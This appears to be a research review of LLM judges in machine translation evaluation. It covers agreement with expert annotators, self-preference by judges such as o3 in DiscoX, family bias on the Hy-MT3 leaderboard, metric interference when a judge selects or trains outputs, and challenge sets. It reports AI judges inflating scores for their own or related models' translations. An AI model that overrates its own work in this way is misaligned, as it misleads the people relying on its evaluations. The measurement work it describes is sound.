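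Garland and Berger had ESA data from earlier campaigns but none from contrastive ESA, so they couldn't find the best cut-off for 2026 in advance. They first compared prompts by how well the scores separated good from bad translations across all possible cut-offs. Among prompts that did this about equally well, they preferred one whose results changed little when the cut-off moved. Such a prompt may do slightly worse than another at the ideal cut-off, but it loses less if the chosen cut-off is wrong. They tested this on only two language pairs with human annotations, English to Chinese and English to German, and supplemented them with Northern Sámi texts to which they had added random errors.

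## Do judges agree with experts as well as experts agree with each other?

Professional translators often disagree about the same translation, so even an excellent judge can't agree with all of them. Judges are therefore compared with a human baseline, which is how well a second annotator agrees with the gold annotation under the same measure. This baseline is often surprisingly low, and several judges now reach it. It is harder to establish whether they also judge as well as an expert.

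### How much annotators agree

Song and colleagues had three professional translators annotate the same pairs of translations using MQM, and recorded which translation each annotator's penalties favoured, or whether the two tied. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Alpha was 0.22 for Chinese to English and 0.23 for English to German, and rose to 0.25 and 0.36 when the translators saw both translations side by side. The researchers deliberately paired systems of similar quality, so a more varied set would probably show higher agreement.

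Annotators aren't consistent with themselves either. When outputs from two systems contained the same error, an annotator marked the same span in both only 27% of the time for Chinese to English and 45% for English to German. When annotators saw the two outputs side by side, these rates rose to 68% and 79%.

For the location of errors, Popov and colleagues scored a second WMT annotator against the gold annotation, then did the same for their single-call judge, ORBIT-SC (figures in %):

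| Language pair | Protocol | F1, second annotator | F1, judge | Ranking, second annotator | Ranking, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | MQM | 35.7 | 39.2 | 60.7 | 60.7 |
| Chinese to English | MQM | 42.9 | 50.0 | 68.7 | 66.9 |
| Czech to German | ESA | 27.2 | 28.3 | 45.3 | 49.3 |
| English to Italian | ESA | 22.6 | 19.4 | 48.0 | 53.3 |
| English to Chinese | ESA | 16.7 | 18.3 | 41.3 | 40.0 |

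For English to Chinese, the judge and the second annotator have similar F1 scores, but the judge has much higher recall and lower precision. The second annotator found 15.5% of the errors in the gold annotation, and 18.1% of the annotator's marks matched a gold error. The judge found 61.5%, but only 10.7% of its marks matched. Neither agrees closely with the gold annotation, so the judge's slightly higher F1 is weak evidence of its skill. The MQM results are better evidence because the annotators agree more with each other.

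### Annotators entered as metrics

*Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?* (Proietti, Perrella and Navigli, 2025) ranks people and metrics together. It uses seven WMT test sets from 2020 to 2024 in which several annotators rated the same translations. It takes one complete set of MQM annotations as the gold standard and scores every other set of human ratings as if a metric had produced it. The scores use WMT's 2024 measures, which are SPA for systems and pairwise accuracy with tie calibration for segments.

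WMT splits each test set among several raters, so the same person could contribute to both the gold and a baseline. The baseline would then partly measure that person's agreement with themselves. To avoid this, Proietti and colleagues searched for the largest set of segments whose annotations they could divide between groups that shared no raters. For English to German in 2020, six raters had between them annotated every translation three times. The researchers divided them into three groups, used one as gold and entered the other two in the ranking.

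The table gives selected results, with SPA first and segment accuracy second (in %). The trained metric is BLEURT-20 in 2020 and a version of MetricX after that.

| Test set | Human annotators | GEMBA judge | Trained metric | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German, 2020 | 96.5 / 58.9 and 90.4 / 56.8 | – | 85.5 / 51.7 | 44.4 / 41.1 |
| English to German, 2022 | 92.6 / 61.1 and 94.5 / 55.6 | – | 92.3 / 59.3 | 65.0 / 46.5 |
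| English to German, 2023 | 97.1 / 56.6 and 95.2 / 60.0 | 97.1 / 59.2 | 94.9 / 61.7 | 84.5 / 49.2 |
| Chinese to English, 2023 | 95.5 / 51.7 and 95.2 / 52.9 | 93.2 / 52.8 | 91.6 / 53.1 | 80.9 / 43.1 |
| English to Spanish, 2024 | 80.1 / 63.8 (ESA) | 85.7 / 67.7 | 79.8 / 69.2 | 60.7 / 61.0 |

The MQM annotators stayed consistently at the top only in 2020. The best evidence for LLM judges comes from the 2023 data, where GEMBA-MQM was statistically tied with both groups of MQM annotators at ranking systems, while BLEU was far behind. GEMBA-MQM was also a prompted model in a blind test, so it hadn't learned these raters' habits from their scores.

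Nevertheless, Proietti and colleagues consider it premature to claim human parity. One reason is the segment-level measure, which an earlier study had found to favour evaluators with continuous scores. Human scores are coarser and tie more often, and tie calibration can turn small differences into ties but can't break ties an annotator has already made. In the Spanish data, the source-only sentinel reaches 61.0%, which is the share of pairs that tie in the MQM gold, and the human ESA annotation beats it by less than three points. With the ESA annotation as gold, far fewer pairs tie and the sentinel falls to 15.4%. The professional MQM annotation then gets 34.6%, well below BLEU's 49.4%. The MQM annotation's many ties lower its score, so this result isn't evidence that BLEU judges Spanish translations better than the professionals do.

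They also doubt some of the annotations. An additional comparison for English to German in 2023 covered only the 145 segments that every group had annotated, including two groups that used ESA. The ESA groups reached an SPA of 90.4% and 89.1%, statistically tied with BLEU at 88.0%, which makes them a weak baseline that is easy to match.

The test may also have been too easy for the translation systems. On the Spanish data, the sentinel that reads only the translation was statistically tied with the human ESA annotation at ranking systems (78.5% against 80.1%) and scored higher on segments. Because it did this without seeing the source, the translations probably differed mainly in small points of fluency, so the data would show little of an expert's advantage.

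Finally, a metric can outrank a human by imitating the gold annotators rather than by judging better. Proietti and colleagues cite a metric that agreed exceptionally well with the raters because its developers had tuned it to them. Proietti and colleagues' own results held when they used other human annotations as gold, including some made under other protocols, so fitting one group of raters can't explain all of those results.

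### When finding errors and ranking disagree

Popov and colleagues collected their own human baselines for English to Russian. One is the third of their three experts, whom they scored exactly as they scored the judges. They also tested assessors, who are Russian speakers with advanced English but no required training in translation, and the ESA annotations from WMT itself (figures in %):

| Annotator or judge | Recall | Precision | F1 | Ranking by MQM penalty |
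|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third expert | 46.8 | 44.3 | 45.5 | 75.3 |
| Assessor, two translations in view | 39.3 | 47.1 | 42.8 | 68.0 |
| Assessor, one translation in view | 31.8 | 46.4 | 37.7 | 65.0 |
| WMT annotator | 12.3 | 61.9 | 20.6 | 42.7 |
| ORBIT-MC (three models, merged) | 60.3 | 45.8 | 52.1 | 69.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, single call | 45.0 | 51.2 | 47.9 | 74.7 |

Whether a judge is as good as a human depends on which human it is compared with. The experts spent a median of 14 minutes on each segment and the assessors 5 minutes, while WMT's annotators took about 68 seconds. All the judges in the main comparison had a higher F1 than the WMT annotator.

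ORBIT-MC beats the expert by 6.6 points at finding errors but trails by 6 points at choosing the better translation. Its lead is largest for serious errors. It found 82.0% of those in the gold annotation, while the expert found 65.3%. But ORBIT-MC merges the work of three models, and three experts who merged their lists would also find more errors than one expert does.

A judge can do well at finding errors and still rank translations badly, because a ranking depends on the difference between two penalties. Suppose two translations of the pharmacy notice both contain the awkward "by way of exception", and the second also has "close" for "closes". An expert gives them 1 and 2 penalty points and prefers the first. A judge that marks only the awkward phrase in the first translation and only the grammar error in the second gives each 1 point. Its F1 is 80%, since it found two of the three errors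 and raised no false alarms, but its scores don't show which translation is better.

The experts saw both translations at once, which makes this kind of slip less likely, as the consistency figures from Song and colleagues suggest. The judges saw one translation at a time. When they were shown both, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy in this ranking rose from 68.0% to 73.3%, but Claude Opus 4.6's stayed at 65.7%. Part of the expert's advantage in ranking may therefore come from seeing the translations together. Misjudged severity probably explains less of the advantage, because the experts also rated many major errors too low.

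The term "expert-level" is therefore meaningful only for a named task. Popov and colleagues use it for finding errors and for ranking by separate accuracy and fluency scores, where ORBIT-MC reached 67.7% and 73.7%, compared with the expert's 67.3% and 70.0%. For ranking by MQM penalty, they claim only that ORBIT-MC beats the assessors, and its lead of 1.3 points is four pairs out of 300. Gemini 3.1 Pro on its own comes within two pairs of the expert. Even at finding errors, how the expert ranks against the single-call judges depends on the rule for matching spans.

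### A panel of ten annotators

*Hy-MT3* reports a comparison of Tencent's TransRubric judge with a larger panel. Ten professional annotators who had studied English scored, from 0 to 100, 651 translations between Chinese and English. There were three translations of each of 217 source texts, which also gives 651 pairs of translations of the same text to compare. English translation experts revised these scores, and the average of the revised scores became the gold standard.

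TransRubric preferred the same translation as the gold standard in 59.9% of pairs, while the annotators averaged 54.7%. Three annotators did better than the judge, with 61.3%, 60.4% and 60.1%. The best annotator agreed with the gold standard on nine more pairs than the judge did (399 versus 390), so the order of the top four could easily be chance. The judge's lead over the average annotator is larger, at about 34 pairs.

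The annotators' own scores went into the gold standard, which Tencent acknowledges may favour them. The design also helped TransRubric, which averages the scores of two language models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.5, while each annotator worked alone. Averaging removes some random error and makes ties less common. If an annotator gave two translations the same round number, that pair probably counted as a miss. The average annotator's accuracy of 54.7% is also close to the 50% that guessing would give if nothing tied, so it is a weak baseline.

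Tencent also emphasises the judge's stability. Over ten runs, its scores for the same translation had an average standard deviation of 3.3 points, against 15.6 points for the ten annotators. But the first figure measures how much one judge varies between runs, while the second measures how much ten people differ from each other. A strict annotator who scores everything 20 points lower than a lenient one increases the spread of the annotators' scores, even if both rank the translations identically. A fair comparison would either have one annotator score the same texts repeatedly or compare ten different judges with the ten people.

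Stable scores can still be inaccurate. A program that gave every translation 80 points would have a spread of zero and be useless. Tencent also has an interest in the result, because it developed TransRubric and uses it as the main measure of its own translation models. The panel supports the modest claim that this judge agrees with a revised consensus more often than a typical annotator does.

### From equal agreement to equal judgement

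Even if a judge agrees with the gold annotation exactly as often as a second expert does, there are three objections to concluding that it judges equally well.

Errors in the gold annotation lower the scores of both judges and experts. If the gold annotator picks the better of two translations 75% of the time, and a second expert is equally accurate but makes independent mistakes, they agree on only 62.5% of pairs (56.25% where both are right and 6.25% where both are wrong). A perfect judge would agree with the gold annotation on only 75%. Independent errors like these don't change whether the judge or the expert scores higher, so equal agreement with the gold annotation would still mean equal accuracy. However, they halve the gap between the two in this example, from 25 percentage points to 12.5, so a small test can miss a real difference.

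As gold annotations get closer to random, all evaluators score about the same against them, so a human baseline should clearly outperform crude metrics before judges are compared with it. The 2023 MQM annotators pass this check, but the 2024 Spanish ones don't. Better gold annotations also help. Riley and colleagues found that a second pass improves MQM annotations, and they consider accurate gold spans critical for developing judges that mark errors. In *Towards better measurement of progress in machine translation*, Proietti (2026) also calls for tying metric rankings to human performance and for tests that stay difficult as systems improve.

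The second objection is that a judge can match average opinion without noticing what the best expert notices. If four of five annotators don't realize that *halb sechs* means half past five, a judge that makes the same mistake agrees with four of them, and the one who is right looks like the outlier. Older evidence suggests that skilled readers notice more. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018), which re-examined Microsoft's claim of human parity in Chinese to English translation, found that professional translators agreed with each other more than non-experts did and saw a wider gap between human and machine output.

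In defence of the judges, a single expert's extra marks are sometimes just personal taste, and averaging several opinions is a sound way to filter that out. ORBIT-MC also found more of the serious errors than the third expert did, so it doesn't catch only the obvious ones. But it gets credit only for errors that a gold expert marked. A stronger test would have experts discuss every disputed mark, including those only the judge made, and then score the judge and each expert against the agreed list. Popov and colleagues reconciled annotations this way for their worked examples, but not for their test set.

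The third objection, and the hardest to answer, is that shared mistakes count as agreement. Suppose the gold annotator is wrong on 25 of 100 pairs and a judge is wrong on 35. If 20 of their mistakes coincide, they agree on 80 pairs. The independent expert from the earlier example is right more often than this judge but agrees with the annotator on only 62 or 63. A shared preference for fluent text could cause such overlap, since a hurried annotator and a language model may both accept a smooth sentence that gives the wrong closing time.

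Human experts share mistakes with each other too, which also inflates the human baseline. In the tests by Proietti and colleagues, GEMBA-MQM stayed in the top group for ranking the 2023 English to German systems with each of the three MQM annotations as gold, and also with direct scores on a 0 to 100 scale. This makes it unlikely that the judge merely shares one group's quirks, but it can't rule out a weakness common to people and language models. Detecting such a weakness requires translations with errors that researchers planted, so that the right answer doesn't depend on anyone's annotation.

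## Do judges favour their own translations or similar ones?

A judge and a translator are most likely to share a mistake when they are the same model. A model that mistranslates *halb sechs* as "half past six" will probably misread it again when judging and accept its own error.

Self-preference means that a judge rates its own translations higher than expert assessments of their quality justify. Family preference is the same tendency towards translations by other models from the judge's developer. These models often share the judge's training data and design. Metric interference arises when developers use a judge to build a translation system or select its output, then evaluate the result with that judge or a related one. It can affect translations from any company.

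None of this requires the judge to know whose text it is reading. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which judges gave higher scores to text they found easier to predict. A model can easily predict its own wording, and probably that of other models in the same family.

### Preference, quality and leniency

A high score for the judge's own output proves little, because the translation may really be better or the judge may be generous to everyone. Here are invented averages for two judges, each scoring its own translations and a rival's:

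| Scored by | Own translations | Rival's translations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 80 | 70 | 10 |
| Judge A | 92 | 82 | 10 |
| Judge B | 92 | 76 | 16 |

Judge A scores its own translations 10 points above its rival's, and the experts' scores show the same gap. It scores both systems 12 points higher than the experts do, which is leniency rather than self-preference. Judge B scores its own translations 12 points higher than the experts do, but its rival's only 6 points higher. Neither quality nor general leniency explains the extra 6 points it gives itself.

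Spiliopoulou and colleagues turn this comparison into a regression. Leaving out a term for the aspect of quality being scored, it is

*J* = *δ* + *βS* + *γ* × own + *λ* × family + error,

where *J* is the judge's score and *S* the human score for the same text. The judge's leniency is *δ*, and *β* is the number of points by which its score rises when the human score rises by one. "Own" is 1 if the judge wrote the text and 0 otherwise. "Family" is 1 if a different model from the same family wrote it. Self-preference is therefore *γ*, and family preference is *λ*.

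Simple subtraction is misleading when a judge uses a narrower range of scores than the experts do. For example, a judge with no self-preference might always give a score of 45 + 0.5*S*. If experts give its own translations 90 and a rival's 70, the judge gives them 90 and 80. It overrates only the rival, so it appears biased against itself. A weak translation model that scored by the same formula would appear to favour itself. The regression avoids this error by estimating *β*.

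To estimate *γ*, researchers need human scores for translations by the judge and by other models, preferably with some overlap in quality. To estimate *λ*, they also need translations by models related to the judge. They need the human scores to separate preference from quality, and the other models' translations to separate preference from leniency.

Noisy human scores can still produce a false *γ*. If noise accounts for 30% of the variance in the human scores within each group, and the judge's translations are truly 10 points better than the others, the regression attributes about 3 of those points to self-preference. This problem matters for translation because experts often disagree, but averaging several annotators' scores reduces it.

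Spiliopoulou and colleagues applied the method to nine models that both wrote and judged answers to 596 prompts, with three human raters per answer. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed both self-preference and family preference. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B rated its own answers lower than their quality warranted. The results show that self-preference varies between models, but they don't measure how large it is in translation, because the tasks were question answering and summarisation.

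### o3 and Gemini as judges of their own translations

The clearest translation data come from Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *DiscoX*, a benchmark by ByteDance and Peking University. It contains 200 long specialist texts to translate between Chinese and English. The judging procedure checks accuracy, fluency and style in separate prompts, and uses lists of required terms written by experts. The researchers ran it with three judges on a sample of the texts and compared the results with experts' scores. An asterisk marks a judge's score for its own translations:

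| Scored by | Gemini 2.5 Pro's translations | Claude 4's | o3's | DeepSeek-R1's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 61.35 | 57.45 | 51.70 | 51.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.66* | 67.90 | 62.96 | 67.82 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 64.70 | 64.86 | 62.50 | 63.04* |
| o3 | 74.96 | 71.10 | 77.54* | 72.78 |

o3 ranked itself first, although the experts had ranked it third. It is a lenient judge in general and scored the other three systems an average of 16.3 points above the experts' figures. For its own translations the excess was 25.8 points, which leaves an own-output lift of about 9.6 points.

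Some of that lift could come from a narrow scoring range, since all three judges scored the two weaker systems more generously. Comparing o3 with DeepSeek-R1 largely avoids this problem because the experts rated them almost equal. o3 scored its own translations 4.8 points higher than DeepSeek-R1's, while Gemini scored o3's translations 4.9 points lower and DeepSeek-R1 scored them 0.5 points lower.

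Gemini also ranked its own translations first, but so did the experts. It overrated its own translations by 8.3 points and the others by an average of 12.8, so these figures show no sign of self-preference. DeepSeek-R1 overrated its own translations more than it overrated the others on average, but Gemini overrated DeepSeek-R1's translations even more, so the difference is probably not due to self-preference.

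Partly for this reason, Zhao and colleagues chose Gemini as their main judge. In the full benchmark, Gemini ranked GPT-5 above itself. The comparison showing o3's lift covers only four systems and reports no margins of error, so the size of the lift is uncertain, but expert-written lists of required terms evidently didn't prevent it.

### A leaderboard with a contestant on the panel

On the leaderboard in *Hy-MT3*, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is both a contestant and, with Qwen3.5, one of the two TransRubric judges. A second score comes from a GEMBA prompt run on GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model. These are the six highest averages for models in thinking mode, in which they reason before translating:

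| Translation model | TransRubric (rank) | GEMBA (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94.09 (1) | 82.68 (4) |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 92.13 (2) | 82.77 (3) |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 92.08 (3) | 82.96 (2) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.84 (4) | 83.25 (1) |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 91.45 (5) | 82.56 (5) |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 89.92 (6) | 82.23 (6) |

DeepSeek ranks first when it is one of the judges and fourth when another company's model judges alone. Because TransRubric averages two judges' scores, DeepSeek's whole lead over Kimi would be explained if it gave its own translations 3.9 extra points. In *DiscoX*, o3 favoured its own translations by more points than that, though on a different scale.

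Other results in the same report weaken this explanation. On the WMT26 test set, GPT-OSS ranked DeepSeek second, 0.05 points behind Qwen3.8-Max. DeepSeek's lower overall rank comes mainly from translation between Mandarin and languages such as Tibetan and Uyghur, where GPT-OSS scored it 3.9 points below GPT-6.1-Sol. On a set of difficult Chinese–English texts, DeepSeek came second to Kimi even when DeepSeek was on the judging panel.

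The second judge, GPT-OSS, isn't neutral either, since it comes from the same company as GPT-6.1-Sol. GPT-6.1-Sol rises one place under GPT-OSS, while Qwen3.8-Max stays fifth whether or not a Qwen model is judging. GPT-6.1-Sol's rise is consistent with self-preference but doesn't establish it, because the two scores use different prompts, the top four models are within 0.6 points of each other under GEMBA, and there are no human scores for these translations. Comparing the DeepSeek and Qwen judges' separate scores would at least show whether DeepSeek's lead depends on the DeepSeek judge's scores.

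### When a model also writes the test

Developers who need a quick benchmark can ask a model to write the source texts as well as judge the translations. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* with Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. Each model wrote 200 texts in each of four languages (Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo), all three translated them into English, and the model that had written the texts scored the translations. All three models ranked themselves first overall, though at most one of them can be the best translator in general.

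To find out where the advantage came from, the researchers also had MetricX, a trained metric unrelated to the three models, score the translations. They measured bias as the average rank a model received on its own benchmark minus the average rank it received on the other two models' benchmarks. A negative value means that the model did better on its own:

| Set-up | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
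|---|---|---|---|
| Model writes the texts, MetricX scores | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| Model writes the texts and scores | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |

If the two effects are additive, most of Claude's advantage came from judging and most of GPT-4.1's from writing the test. A model that writes the test may really translate those texts better than its rivals do, but the texts are a poor sample of what users would want translated. Xu and colleagues found that each model's texts resembled one another more than they resembled the other models' texts, even when the topics differed. When a model had to write a reference along with each source text, it also produced texts that it could translate better.

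The bias measure can mislead because it compares a model's own verdict with those of its peers, which may also favour themselves. Suppose three models are equally good and only GPT-4.1 is biased. It ranks itself first and the other two joint second, while Gemini and Claude rank all three joint first. (The published average ranks imply that tied models share the better place.) GPT-4.1 then gets a bias of 1 − 1 = 0, while Gemini gets 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, although it judged fairly. Each model's ranking of itself as first is therefore stronger evidence than the exact size of any model's bias.

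The same paper reports that the models also favoured themselves when they judged translations of texts written by people, where no model could gain an advantage from having written the test. But the main experiments use languages with little training data, because all three models score almost perfectly on widely used ones. Those experiments therefore don't show how strong the effect would be for English to German.

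Using models to choose test items can also put those models at a disadvantage. For *M-GATE*, Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) had linguists write sentences for a grammar test and kept those that at least two of five models got wrong. They then rescored all models on only the items that one developer's models had not helped select, and repeated this for other developers. Relative to the rest, Meta's models gained 0.11 on the Matthews correlation coefficient, and DeepSeek's and xAI's gained 0.07 each. *M-GATE* tests grammar rather than translation, but *DiscoX* also kept only texts on which two strong models had failed, so its scores may be too low for those two models.

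### How metric interference arises

Suppose a developer has a system produce five translations of each segment, lets a judge pick the best one, and then reports the same judge's average score. The result is misleading for the following reasons:

1. Each score is the sum of the translation's quality and the judge's error.
2. The translation with the highest score is likely to be good, but it is also likely to be one that the judge overrates.
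3. When the same judge evaluates the chosen translation, it repeats the error, and the developer counts it as quality.

A simple case shows the size of the distortion. Suppose the quality of the five candidates and the judge's errors are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 3 and 4 points respectively. The scores then have a standard deviation of 5 points, and the highest of the five is on average 1.16 standard deviations, or 5.8 points, above the mean. Quality accounts for only 9/25 of the variance in the scores, so only 9/25 of that gain, or 2.1 points, is a real improvement in the translations.

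An outside judge with independent errors would give the correct 2.1 points on average. A related judge would give 3.9 if its errors were equally large and had a correlation of 0.5 with the first judge's. Switching to another model from the same family therefore removes only half of the excess.

A judge can also favour translations from a model it helped train. Developers may use a judge to filter training data or as the reward in reinforcement learning, and the translation model then learns to produce what that judge scores highly. If the judge accepts "half past six" as a translation of the German *halb sechs* (half past five), it won't penalise the error in training or in the final evaluation. Pombal and colleagues (2025) discuss this kind of interference in *Adding Chocolate to Mint* and include cases where the evaluation metric is only related to the one used in training.

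The Sanskrit translation study by Bhardwaj and colleagues appears to contain a practical example of a judge favouring similar translations. Its pipeline uses a Gemma model to choose and improve drafts written by Gemma models. A separate judge, GPT-4o-mini, scores only the finished translations. In all 12 versions of the pipeline, the Gemma judge's average score was between 1.9 and 6.8 points higher than GPT-4o-mini's, which the researchers call self-preference.

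The study's design can't show whether the Gemma judge favours translations from Gemma models. Every translation came from a Gemma model, so the gap between the Gemma judge's scores and GPT-4o-mini's could equally mean that the Gemma judge is lenient with all translations or that GPT-4o-mini is strict. Separating these explanations would require translations from other model families and human scores for all the translations.

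The differences between the versions are more informative, because a constant difference in leniency would produce roughly the same gap each time:

| Version | GPT-4o-mini's average | Gemma judge's lead | Gemma judge's average (sum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One translation | 85.27 | 2.84 | 88.11 |
| Best of five translations | 85.58 | 6.79 | 92.37 |
| Full pipeline | 85.90 | 5.43 | 91.33 |

Since GPT-4o-mini was given only finished translations, the Gemma judge must have picked the best of the five. This selection raised the Gemma judge's score by 4.3 points but GPT-4o-mini's by only 0.3, a gap that metric interference would produce. The Gemma judge would also have ranked best-of-five above the full pipeline, whereas GPT-4o-mini scored the full pipeline slightly higher. GPT-4o-mini may miss some real improvements, so the true gain could be larger than 0.3 points, but the published results don't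 depend on the judge that made the selection.

When WMT's organisers published their preliminary automatic ranking for the 2025 campaign, they likewise warned that it might favour systems that re-rank candidates with quality estimation or use minimum Bayes risk decoding, which picks the candidate most similar to the others according to a metric. GPT-4.1 could also have favoured its own translations, because it was one of the two LLM judges and, as Xu and colleagues note, one of the campaign's top-performing translation systems. The ranking helped decide which systems annotators would rate, so an overrated system could take the place of a better one. Any such bias remained in the official result for systems that nobody rated.

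Interference could also affect Tencent's own models, because *Hy-MT3* presents automatic evaluation as a guide to development as well as a measure of progress. On a set of tests translating to and from Chinese, the 30-billion-parameter model improved on its predecessor by 3.6 points under TransRubric but by only 0.3 under GEMBA with GPT-OSS. However, TransRubric may be more sensitive to differences between good translations, since switching on thinking mode in Qwen3.8-Max, which Tencent didn't develop, also raised its score on those tests more under TransRubric (1.4 points) than under GEMBA (0.3). The new Tencent model has the highest overall average among models in non-thinking mode under both scores, so its first place doesn't depend on TransRubric.

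### Outside judges, mixed panels and human scores

The simplest remedy for self-preference is a judge from a company that has no system in the comparison and whose models were not used to build one. This is easy when testing a single new system. But on a leaderboard that includes all the major developers, almost every strong judge is related to one of the systems being ranked. A weaker, unrelated judge may avoid self-preference but make more mistakes of other kinds.

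A panel of judges from different companies reduces the effect of any one judge's self-preference. With three judges, an own-output lift of 9 points adds only 3 to the average. But contestants with a judge on the panel still get this bonus, and the others don't. One could remove it by ignoring each judge's scores for its own translations, but this causes a new problem if the judges differ in leniency. Recalculating the *DiscoX* figures shows what happens:

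| Scoring method | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 4 | o3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 61.4 | 57.5 | 51.7 | 51.3 |
| o3 alone | 75.0 | 71.1 | 77.5 | 72.8 |
| Average of the three judges | 69.8 | 68.0 | 67.7 | 67.9 |
| Same, without scores for own translations | 69.8 | 68.0 | 62.7 | 70.3 |
| Same, adjusted for leniency | 66.0 | 64.6 | 61.5 | 65.2 |

Averaging the three judges' scores moves o3 from first place to last, close to where the experts ranked it, but doesn't restore the experts' six-point gap between Claude and the two weakest systems. Excluding each judge's scores for its own translations puts DeepSeek-R1 first, although the experts put it last. DeepSeek-R1 is the strictest of the three judges, so its translations benefit when its scores for them are excluded.

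The last row corrects for this by estimating a constant leniency for each judge, and gives the scores on DeepSeek-R1's scale. Gemini is first again, but DeepSeek-R1 is still ahead of Claude. The remaining error comes from the Gemini and o3 judges, which both overrate DeepSeek-R1's translations, so it isn't self-preference. A panel can only cancel out preferences that differ between its members.

Burkert and colleagues use a panel of judges from three providers and a different task. Each model translates an English text into another language and then translates the result back into English. The judges compare the two English texts, so they don't need to know the other language. The researchers also measure the panel's self-preference and check its scores against those of professional annotators. These checks are still necessary because the tested model writes the final English text, and a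 judge from the same family may favour its wording.

Translating a text back into English can also hide errors from any panel. A model might wrongly treat German *halb fünf* (4:30) as half past five. It would then translate "half past five" as *halb fünf*, and *halb fünf* back as "half past five". The two English texts would match, but a customer reading the German would arrive an hour early. Burkert and colleagues acknowledge the general objection that a matching back-translation doesn't guarantee that the translation itself is faithful.

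Of these remedies, only human scores can show how large a preference is. Experts rate a sample of translations from each system, and researchers estimate *γ* and *λ* for each judge and subtract them from its other scores. The sample has to be fairly large. If the difference between a judge's score and an expert's has a standard deviation of 15 points across segments, estimating the judge's self-preference to within 2 points requires about 300 of its own translations and 900 by other models. Even that margin would be larger than the gap between second and fifth place on the Hy-MT3 leaderboard.

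The correction may not carry over to other texts or a new version of the model. It also doesn't remove metric interference, which depends on how developers built each translation system. Two systems based on the same model can need different corrections if only one used the judge to select its output. Developers should therefore disclose which judges and metrics they used in training and selection, so evaluators can choose an unrelated one.

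## Which errors do judges miss, and what sways their scores?

Agreement figures average over every kind of error, so a judge can do well on them and still fail on one kind nearly every time. Researchers look for such failures with challenge sets, collections of translations with deliberately planted errors. Each item usually pairs a good translation with a copy that contains one error, and a judge passes if it scores the good one higher.

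WMT runs a contest in which "breakers" submit challenge sets to test the judges. In 2026, the organisers added these to the test sets for all three main tasks and gave the breakers the scores to analyse. Some challenge sets cover cases that ordinary test data rarely contain. *MSLC25* (Knowles, Larkin and Lo, 2025), for example, used very poor translations, empty strings and text in the wrong language.

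### Reading the translation but not the source

The German instruction *Sie müssen die Tabletten nicht mit Milch einnehmen* tells patients that milk is optional. Here are two invented translations:

- Clumsy but correct: "It is not necessary that you take the tablets with the milk."
- Fluent but wrong: "You must not take the tablets with milk."

A judge that attends mainly to the English will prefer the one that forbids milk. To find out how much judges rely on each text, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in the Source Language*, gave five models the translation alone, then with the source, the reference or both. The table shows the share of system pairs that three of them ordered correctly on the WMT22 data (in %):

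| Given with the translation | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 70B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.9 | 73.7 | 72.6 |
| Source | 87.6 | 80.7 | 64.6 |
| Reference | 89.1 | 88.7 | 79.6 |
| Both | 87.6 | 84.3 | 77.0 |

Given only the translation, GPT-3.5 ranked systems more accurately than BLEU, which had the reference and reached 70.8%. Systems that write fluently also tend to translate accurately, so a judge can do fairly well by assessing fluency alone. Adding the source helped GPT-3.5 rank systems but slightly lowered its agreement with the experts on single Chinese to English sentences. For the three smallest models, adding the source also made system rankings less accurate. All five models did worse with the source and reference together than with the reference alone. Fine-tuning a small Llama model on MQM data didn't change this pattern for single sentences.

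Large models no longer have the problem in this general form, and the best of them now judge well from the source without a reference. Small models may still have it. High agreement doesn't prove that a judge checks the source, because the sentinel metric that uses only the translation can also rank highly.

Planted or hand-picked errors are a better check. Huang and colleagues took 50 English to German translations, each with a critical error such as a wrong number, name or negation, and asked models to mark the errors given only the source and the translation. GPT-3.5 marked the whole critical span in 55% of cases and Llama 2 70B in 75%. Less than a fifth of the text they marked belonged to the critical errors. That figure may understate the models' precision, because the researchers labelled only one error per sentence and some of the other marks could have been right.

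Newer models still miss serious errors if the prompt is poor. On the English to Russian data of Popov and colleagues, GPT-5.4 found 45.0% of the serious errors with the GEMBA-MQM prompt. With the brief RATE prompt and two carefully annotated examples, it found 74.7%, more than the third expert's 65.3%. The RATE prompt benefits from using the annotators' definition of an error, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that many of GEMBA-MQM's misses come from its instructions rather than the model's ability to understand Russian.

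LLM judges aren't the only ones that favour fluent text. *Penalizing Length* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites work from 2022 in which trained metrics gave high scores to fluent translations that had lost the meaning, and human DA ratings seem to favour fluency too. LLM judges may even be better at scoring sentences like the one about milk. On one linguistic test set at WMT in 2024, GEMBA did poorly overall but was the best at scoring German negation errors.

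### Omissions and additions

Suppose the source says *Nehmen Sie täglich eine Tablette nach dem Essen*, "Take one tablet daily after meals". A translation could omit something ("Take one tablet daily") or add something ("Take one tablet daily after meals with plenty of water"). Both are good English. A judge has to check that everything in the source appears in the translation to catch the omission, and do the reverse to catch the addition. Prompts that ask for error spans direct attention to the words in the translation, but an omission leaves no words there to mark.

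In *XQ-MEval* (2026), researchers use a language model to make such pairs in bulk. The model picks part of a sentence and either deletes one phrase with important information, but never a whole clause, or adds words whose content isn't in the original. Short deletions usually leave a grammatical sentence. When they don't, a judge can pass the test by detecting the bad grammar rather than the missing information.

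*AskQE* (2025) planted errors of several kinds and scored the results with two trained metrics. For xCOMET higher is better, and for MetricX lower is better:

| Change | xCOMET, Spanish | xCOMET, French | MetricX, Spanish | MetricX, French |
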